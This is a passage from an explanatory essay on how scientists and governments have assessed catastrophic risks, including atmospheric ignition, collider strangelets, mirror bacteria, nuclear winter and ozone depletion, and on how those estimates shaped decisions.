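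LA-602 concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but gives no probability. It leaves open a distant possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, the three physicists called for more work. Their exaggerated inputs allowed for errors in measurement, but not for a process they had left out of the calculation.

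The report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, so it cannot have been the basis for going ahead with the test. The earlier calculations could have been, and by Bethe's account they had settled the matter well before July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire. The participants seem to have grown more certain with time. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and thirty years later he called it simply impossible. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

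The possibility of a runaway reaction did not visibly change any decision. According to Philip Ball in Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer carried on with the project while others worked on the risk, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The idea also reached the German leadership, and Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a burning planet, but Ball attributes the weakness of the German project to doubts that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war.

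### The three-in-a-million figure

The best-known number from this episode comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not proceed if the chance of the explosion vaporising the earth were more than about three in a million. Calculation then showed that the chance was slightly less, and the project went on.

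If this happened, it is an unusually clear case of an estimate governing a decision, because Compton set a limit and then compared the estimate with it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million means roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found nothing in LA-602 that would yield it. When Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations and so went on worrying. Ball questions the interview itself, because many of Buck's quotations repeat almost word for word a memoir Compton had written three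 years earlier.

Kent still thinks Compton probably said it. Compton never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as having gambled with the future of humanity. If he did say it, the number is poor evidence about the physics, but it suggests that Compton regarded three in a million as close to the highest risk he could accept in wartime. The figure comes from a recollection long after the event, and no document from the time supports it.

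The figure's later effect is easier to trace. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the actual probability of disaster. Bethe answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities". Inside Science reports that, as the article drew attention, the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory was asked to reassess the risk and told the Department of Energy that ignition was completely impossible. Although the figure had no calculation behind it, it seems to have prompted the fuller analysis that two Livermore physicists published in 1979. They calculated that the oceans could sustain such a reaction only if the water held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

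People still repeat the figure, not always accurately. The addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The "Compton constant" described earlier takes its name from the same story.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible but mentioned another theoretical danger, the strangelet. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes the irony that Wilczek's reply was meant to reassure people but started a larger fear.

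A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, particles absent from ordinary atoms. If strangelets existed, were stable and carried a negative charge, one could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Most theorists expected any strangelet to have a positive charge, which would repel nuclei.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They were Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016). Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, covered black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" all three and that there was no reason to delay the machine.

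The panel also made an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and some of these collisions resemble those in the collider. Suppose the Moon has experienced 100,000 times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce in ten years. If RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet over those ten years, cosmic rays should by now have made about one on the Moon. A much higher risk would make the Moon's survival very surprising, so 1 in 100,000 serves as an upper bound.

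The bound is softer than it looks. When the expected number of such events is one, the chance that none occurs is

e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

so the Moon could easily have survived even if the risk were as high as the bound. To exclude a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number has to be about three, which raises the bound to 3 in 100,000. The comparison also has a physical gap. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, while a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would produce a fast one that might break up before doing any harm.

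Dar and colleagues, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close that gap by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in stars and destroy them, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. They concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but conceded that someone could always invent a hypothesis to defeat the argument.

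The table shows the bounds as Kent states them, for ten years of operation. The last column gives each bound multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
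| Rate of exploding stars, rapid destruction of the earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

These are upper bounds rather than estimates. They give the largest risk consistent with what astronomers see, and the true risk may well be zero.

### Who decided what risk was acceptable

Kent mainly criticised the physicists' improvised standard of safety. The first version of the Brookhaven report gave weaker bounds than those in the table, and described two of them, one about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over that period, their bound of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to one, so it could not rule out the destruction of the earth in that time.

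After Kent criticised these statements, the Brookhaven panel removed its reassurances, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and relied instead on its theoretical arguments. But Kent's understanding was that the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek fresh approval, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to that version.

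For comparison, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste. Regulators would not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that killed about five people. The same number of expected deaths, spread over a catastrophe that killed everyone, gives

5 × 0.000001 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a million billion. The bound from exploding stars, at 2 in a billion per year, is two million times higher. Kent's limit becomes stricter still, around 10⁻²² per year, if the lives of future generations count as much as present ones.

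Some of those involved at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had discussed a looser standard, under which a new risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He also doubted that politicians would have approved RHIC had they known it would kill exactly 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply a bound by the world's population. The objection has some merit, because the result can look like a forecast of deaths when it only describes the worst case that the evidence allows. But anyone who offers the bound alone as proof of safety has to be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound.

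His comparison leaves out the benefits of the research and, deliberately, the theoretical case for safety. Probably no laboratory could show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, either. But his procedural advice does not depend on that number. He wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone did the calculation, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. Otherwise a safety report may look like support for a decision the laboratory has already made.

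RHIC began operating in 2000 without incident. In 2008, before starting the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, CERN published a new review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. It found "no basis for any concerns" and added that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. It also argued that stable black holes would either have destroyed astronomical bodies already or grow too slowly to matter during the life of the solar system. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

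### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ describes the world only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed adding the chance that it isn't:

risk = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. Then

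risk = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 800. A more impressive calculation would hardly help. If the report gave 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the total would still be one in ten million, because almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

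Experts do make such errors. In 1954 American physicists misjudged how one form of lithium would behave in a hydrogen bomb, and the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific released about 15 megatons instead of the 6 they had predicted. In the collider debate, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reason for dismissing black holes. His conclusion held up because physicists found other arguments for it.

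That makes the last number in the formula the hardest to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* puts the chance of an error in the Large Hadron Collider's safety case at between one in ten and one in a hundred, partly because a study found flawed statistics in about a tenth of articles in two leading journals. But many such flaws would not change the result. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in ten billion instead of one in ten thousand, the total in the example falls back to about one in a billion, the figure in the report. Nobody can calculate the chance of disaster given a flaw from an argument that may itself be flawed, so it has to come from judgement or other evidence.

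Critics objected that the reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. People have dropped pencils countless times, however, so the chance of disaster is tiny even without a theory of pencils. Cosmic rays provide a similar record for colliders, though a less exact one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg also turned the doubt on themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and that the report's figure should stand. The risk in the example is then

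0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

or eleven times the reported value.

They recommend arguments that make testable predictions. A second argument also helps if it can fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the extra risk in the example falls from one in ten million to one in ten billion. Kent observed that the collider arguments were not fully independent, because the cosmic-ray bounds also rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave.

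### Holding back without a probability

Biologists faced a similar choice over recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter gave no estimate of how likely an outbreak was.

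In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They used their judgement to sort experiments into levels of risk and set precautions for each level. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained on hold. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as researchers gained experience without any sign of harm.

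Scientists at Asilomar ranked experiments by danger instead of estimating the risk numerically, and the ranking was enough for a biologist to choose a laboratory. Mistakes in it were also fairly easy to correct, because the guidelines could change as evidence came in. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the alarm had been unjustified, but the precautions had delayed most of the research rather than ended it.

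In December 2024, 38 scientists asked for a more lasting restriction. They warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards such cells. Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite ones. Immune systems recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The bacterium could then spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The group thought such a cell was at least a decade away.

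They gave no probability that this would happen. They argued that several defences which normally fail separately would fail together, for the same reason, and that no one could recall the organism after its release. Critics can examine each of those claims in a laboratory without making a mirror cell, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. It also mattered that stopping meant giving up little, far less than stopping the bomb or a finished collider would have. No company sold mirror bacteria, and the group wanted research on mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, to continue. As with the cheap measures discussed earlier, the scientists did not need to agree on a probability.

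Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. They widely opposed making a complete mirror cell but disagreed about earlier steps, especially making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make long-lasting drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats in its annual Doomsday Clock statement and noted that there was still no international plan for dealing with it. Restraint therefore still depended on the scientists and their funders, who now had to weigh the danger against a product that some of them wanted.

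## Nuclear winter and the superpowers

The scientists who warned of nuclear winter in 1983 controlled no weapons, so their calculation could make a difference only by changing the minds of the American and Soviet governments, which together had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons. Biologists, by contrast, can prevent the creation of mirror bacteria by giving up their own experiments. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missile, and some of the scientists have since claimed that their research helped to end the arms race.

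### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometres. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides what could follow into stages that researchers model separately. The burning buildings and fuel give off soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain removes some of it from the lower atmosphere. In light winds the fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in air from all sides. Its rising column can carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it further. Winds spread it around the globe, and the land below darkens and cools.

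Crops would fail well before summer temperatures reached freezing. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) cites the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, which cooled the earth by only about 1°C but brought hard freezes and a "year without a summer" to Europe and America the next year. A fall of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize growing in the United States even if every farm survived the war. Rice is even more sensitive to cold. Gilbert White told a 1985 symposium, described in Resources for the Future's *Thoughts on nuclear winter*, that a single freezing day could destroy Japan's whole crop. Countries far from the fighting would also go hungry, because many relied on North American grain.

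### The 1983 study

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan used their models of how volcanic dust cools the earth to study nuclear war. In *Nuclear winter* (*Science*, 1983), they estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could cut average daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, about eighty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In the main scenario, land temperatures fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below average for 300 days.

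The table gives four of the wars the group modelled, as Sagan lists them.

| Scenario | Megatons | Explosions | Targets and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 5,000 | 10,400 | Military sites and cities |
| Military sites only | 3,000 | 2,250 | Dust from the ground, no fires at all |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | Centres of 100 cities |
| Largest war | 10,000 | 16,160 | Military sites and cities, with more adverse assumptions |

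The cities-only attack used less than 1% of the two countries' strategic firepower, yet it darkened the sky about as much as the main scenario. In the largest war scenario, daylight fell to 0.1% of normal, too little for plants to grow.

A small attack could do this because the smoke depends on what burns more than on the size of the bombs. The weight of smoke is the area on fire, multiplied by the fuel in each square kilometre and by the share of that fuel that rises as smoke. With Sagan's figures for the main scenario, this gives

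inner cities: 12,000 km² × 100,000 tonnes × 1.1% ≈ 13 million tonnes

suburbs: 230,000 km² × 15,000 tonnes × 3.6% ≈ 124 million tonnes

or about 137 million tonnes in all. Sagan thought that severe cooling would begin at around 100 million tonnes. If the suburbs held half as much fuel as he assumed, the total would drop to about 75 million tonnes, below that level. A good deal therefore depended on rough guesses about the wood, oil and plastic in people's houses.

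Sagan also expressed the threshold in warheads, putting it "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000. He argued that the world's arsenals should shrink below that level, at a time when the superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands. This was a convenient target because negotiators can count warheads. But the number of warheads was only a rough guide to the effect on the climate, which also depended on where they exploded. By Sagan's own account, a few hundred explosions over cities might be enough to cause a nuclear winter, while an attack on missile silos might take 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions.

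### Corrections and lost credibility

The 1983 model had only one dimension, height. It treated the planet as all land, although oceans hold heat and keep nearby land warmer. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model that included oceans. According to Ossoff (2016), they described the outcome as a "nuclear fall", apocalyptic only in the very worst case. Autumn temperatures in July could still ruin a harvest, so their revision weakened the case that nuclear war could cause human extinction much more than the case that it could cause famine.

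Government scientists took the danger seriously too. A 1983 internal study at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C and cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by at least 90%, as Portside (2024) reports. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that the effects could be grave. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on the uncertainties.

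Much of the criticism was about how the group had presented its work. Sagan described the findings in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the mass-market magazine *Parade*, before *Science* had published the paper. He worked with a public relations firm and toured college campuses. He wrote in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs* that there appeared to be no significant disagreement about the conclusions, although other scientists had barely had time to examine them. He and a group of biologists said that human extinction could not be ruled out. Seitz (1986) mocked the theory in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

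Sagan had disclosed many of the weaknesses himself. He reported that a three-dimensional model might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40 to 30°C, but he left this correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that would have made the cold last longer. The Los Alamos physicists had made assumptions that exaggerated the danger of igniting the air, which made their finding of safety more convincing. Sagan was arguing that there was a danger, so a margin that increased the estimated cooling made his argument easier to criticise.

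Turco, Toon and their three co-authors defended the theory in 1990. Their paper *Climate and Smoke* argued that later corrections had largely cancelled out. Cities contained only a third to a half as much construction timber as the earliest estimates had assumed, but burning material gave off five to six times as much soot per tonne as first thought, and rain would wash out less of it. They now estimated that a full-scale war would cool land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C in summer. Other reviews suggested that the interiors of continents could cool by 20 to 40°C, which puts Sagan's uncorrected 40°C at the top of the later range. The early temperature estimates hold up fairly well on this evidence, but Sagan was wrong to claim that scientists already agreed.

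### Why the attacker would suffer too

Nuclear winter models estimated the consequences of a nuclear war but not its probability. A leader deciding whether to start a war hardly needed that probability, because the decision itself would determine whether war happened. The models gave such a leader a new reason to hold back. Sagan argued that a large first strike could amount to "national suicide" even if the other side never fired back, because winds would spread the cold and darkness to the attacker's own country.

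In an invented example, a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the enemy would retaliate and kill 100 million of the leader's own people. A first strike then carries 20 million expected deaths at home. If smoke from the strike would also starve 60 million people at home, whatever the enemy did, the total becomes

0.2 × 100 million + 60 million = 80 million

A leader who was certain that the enemy would surrender would still face 60 million deaths. The chance that the science is right does matter, because a leader who put it at one in ten would add 6 million expected deaths instead of 60 million.

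Acting on this kind of self-interest doesn't require trust or a treaty. The argument had to persuade only two governments, whereas AI has many developers outside government. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists this difference among the usual objections to comparing the two technologies. But the argument was weaker as a case for Sagan's main proposal, deep cuts in the arsenals. Governments believed their weapons prevented war, so to judge the proposal they needed to know how likely war was with and without the cuts. Sagan answered that he would far rather live in a world where the climatic catastrophe was impossible, whoever was in charge.

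The Pentagon didn't accept that fear of nuclear winter could replace the threat of retaliation. In its 1985 report to Congress, it said that the United States could not relax its defences in the hope that this fear would restrain Soviet leaders, since nobody could know what they believed or how they would behave in a crisis. Sagan also warned that military planners might respond to his findings by building small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and start few fires. He called them the perfect first-strike weapon for a world that knew about nuclear winter. Later research identified soot from burning cities as the main cause of the cooling, so an attacker who avoided cities had less to fear than the 1983 study suggested.

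### What changed in Washington and Moscow

Congress responded to the publicity about nuclear winter. It held hearings in 1984 and 1985, ordered the Pentagon to review the science and its implications, and then asked for the review again. It also passed a law requiring the government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. These steps were about nuclear winter and came soon after the publicity, and it is hard to see why Congress would have taken them without it.

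There is much less evidence that nuclear winter affected the weapons themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a study for the Pentagon that raised questions about strategy, the choice of targets and civil defence, but the study did not represent official policy. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions. Warhead counts by the 1983 researchers also suggest little effect. Sagan counted about 18,000 American and Soviet strategic warheads in 1983, and Turco and colleagues counted about 25,000 in January 1990. The two counts may differ somewhat in method, but the arsenals had clearly not shrunk towards Sagan's threshold.

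In a February 1985 recording included in Retro Report's documentary, President Reagan said publicly that many reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to have no winner because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He also cited nuclear winter in support of the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield. He had announced that plan in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's article, so the research cannot have been the reason for it. Reagan's remarks show that he knew the argument and found it useful, but not that it changed any of his decisions.

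Soviet views are harder to establish. The Soviet government officially accepted the theory and said it proved the need for arms control on Soviet terms. Leon Gouré, an American specialist on Soviet civil defence, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet doctrine or civil defence. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), an American intelligence assessment, described the leaders' private opinions as unknown.

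Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, is the strongest case for influence. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel in the same documentary, Gorbachev testified that the research had made him more worried about nuclear war and the arms race. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The timing fits, and Gorbachev made the decisions himself, but he was speaking years later and had reason to present his choices as enlightened, so his account is not conclusive.

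Historians disagree about how much influence nuclear winter had. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the debate, concluded that the theory was plausible but did little to shape policy, and that the Reagan administration turned it into an argument for deterrence. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have been too dismissive. He looks beyond official policy to people who used the theory against their own governments. In Moscow, the dissident Vladimir Brodsky and his Trust Group held demonstrations to publicise it, and the authorities put him on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". The Soviet state had promoted the theory abroad, and was embarrassed when its own citizens asked why nobody had told them about it.

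According to Knoblauch's (2014) review of his article, Rubinson lists nuclear winter among the causes that helped end the Cold War, along with human rights, democracy and Gorbachev's policy of openness. Badash and Rubinson can both be largely right, because an idea can trouble a leader and encourage protesters without altering a war plan. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and badly needed to reduce military spending, which alone might have been enough to make him seek cuts. The 1987 treaty is weak evidence in any case, because it abolished intermediate-range missiles but left alone the strategic arsenals, which by Sagan's reckoning were large enough to cause a nuclear winter many times over. The deep cuts came after the Cold War, when both countries had other reasons to make them.

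The evidence therefore supports the view that nuclear winter research affected what Congress discussed and, less certainly, how seriously Gorbachev took the danger. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* claims that the research played a major part in the arms cuts, but the evidence does not support this.

### The dispute over soot since the Cold War

Research almost stopped in the mid-1990s and revived in 2007 with studies of a war between India and Pakistan. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008), Toon, Robock and Turco warned that 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb would threaten the whole world. The group's models showed average cooling of about 1.25°C that lasted for years, with 10% less rain and snow. For a war between the United States and Russia, a modern climate model showed cooling of 7 to 8°C, with temperatures still 4°C below normal after a decade.

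In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, mostly through famine. Both estimates start from an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere, the step scientists dispute most.

In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated the fires themselves, using the same India–Pakistan war scenario and climate model as an earlier study that had found a cooling of up to 1.6°C. Much less soot rose high enough to stay in the air than in the earlier study, and none of the team's simulations produced a nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the team had modelled a fire with too little fuel and no firestorm, unlike the fires that would burn in crowded South Asian cities. A 2020 study at Livermore found a stronger effect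 on the climate than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier study had.

Each side may be biased. Los Alamos and Livermore design American nuclear weapons, while foundations and campaign groups that favour disarmament have paid for much of the other side's research. Better data on how cities burn would do more to settle the dispute than examining either side's motives.

Governments have paid far less attention to nuclear winter than they did in the 1980s. Scouras and colleagues found no congressional hearings on the newer studies and no visible interest from India or Pakistan. They attribute the decline mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. Congress did order a new review from the National Academies in its defence law for 2021. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025),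 examined each link from the weapons used to the effects on society and found large uncertainties. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 experts on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. Three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia, voted against it.

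## Ozone loss, the Montreal Protocol and the CFC makers

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used to cool refrigerators, propel the contents of spray cans and clean electronic parts. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments limited the chemicals that these scientists had warned about, whereas they never cut their nuclear arsenals to the level that nuclear winter researchers proposed. Six months after the Montreal agreement, DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised to stop making them.

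### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFC molecules contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, then worked out what would become of them. The gas drifts up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl). That atom takes part in two reactions:

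Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, a loose oxygen atom removes that oxygen atom from the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Molina and Rowland predicted in 1974 that continued use of CFCs could cause significant ozone loss, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

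CFCs last for about a century, so natural processes remove only about 1% of the stock in the air each year. Suppose the air already holds fifteen years' worth of emissions. The stock then stops growing only when

emissions = 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 of the present rate

which requires a cut of 85%. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the same figure in 1986, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy. If countries merely froze their emissions, CFCs would go on building up for decades.

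### Falling estimates and a growing treaty

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant.

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone | Next step in policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans (1978) |
| 1979 | About 16% | The EPA proposes limits on other uses (1980) |
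| 1982 | 5–9% | The United States starts to support international controls (1983) |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention (1985) |

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) cites a 1971 estimate that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. At that rate, the ozone loss forecast in 1979 would have caused about 112,000 extra cases a year, and the loss forecast in 1984 would have caused between 14,000 and 28,000. If the size of the estimate had determined policy, interest in a treaty should have faded in those years.

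The ban on CFCs in spray cans didn't depend on a precise forecast either. Americans had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in them. People could easily picture skin cancer, and they lost little by giving up spray cans. In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by affecting the stratosphere, so the agency did not have to prove harm or calculate its probability.

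European governments rejected similar bans. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers, had great influence on the British government. After Ronald Reagan became president, American policy stalled too. In 1982, members of the American delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

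A year later the administration asked other countries to adopt the same ban. By then the EPA had a new head, William Ruckelshaus, and the proposal would cost Americans almost nothing because their companies already complied with the ban. In 1985 American negotiators also pointed to a new theory that ozone might collapse suddenly, and Europeans accused them of scaremongering. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

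British scientists reported two months later that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. No model had predicted this. The "hole" alarmed the public far more than a slow global decline had, although scientists still disagreed about its cause. Governments signed the Protocol before aircraft measurements showed that chlorine was responsible.

In the negotiations that followed, the United States proposed an eventual cut of up to 95%, and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They compromised on a freeze from 1989, a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with countries that did not join. It also required regular scientific reviews, so that governments could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

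### The calculation in the White House

By the spring of 1987 the EPA favoured strict controls, while the Office of Management and Budget doubted they were worthwhile. The cabinet's Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May to settle the American position. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library holds the papers from that meeting in *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987).

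Five days before the meeting, the Council of Economic Advisers asked for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the background paper. Its draft, in Moore (1987), *Ozone Background Paper*, drew on the EPA's risk assessment. A freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. The economists valued these lives at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost of the controls at no more than $13 billion:

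$1,328 billion ÷ $13 billion ≈ 100

They counted only deaths, leaving out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and damage to crops. A further 30% cut, which would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, also looked worthwhile, though by a smaller margin.

Because estimated benefits were 100 times the costs, the economists did not need an accurate forecast. Benefits would still have roughly matched costs if the EPA had overestimated the deaths a hundredfold. The background paper gave plenty of reasons for doubt. Measured ozone above 35 kilometres exceeded the models' predictions by as much as 30 to 50%. Ground stations with the longest records showed no trend, while satellites showed a decline that might have come from a drifting sensor or a volcanic eruption. The estimate of deaths also assumed that people would not start to avoid the sun. In their talking points, the economists replied that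 having to stay indoors or cover up would also be a loss, since people value being able to go outside freely.

The treatment of future lives mattered more. Economists usually discount later benefits, and the deaths in this case would occur over many decades. A benefit of $1 million in 2075 was worth about $175,000 in 1987 at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only about $6,000 at 6%. According to DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, officials recognised that this was partly an ethical question and adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. He concludes that, on that principle, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

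The evidence that the calculation mattered is unusually direct. Richard Benedick, the State Department official who presented the issue at the meeting, called the economists' study "a major break" in the dispute. The study came from the president's own economists and reached the decision-makers before they decided. But Benedick had argued for strict controls himself, and he was writing afterwards.

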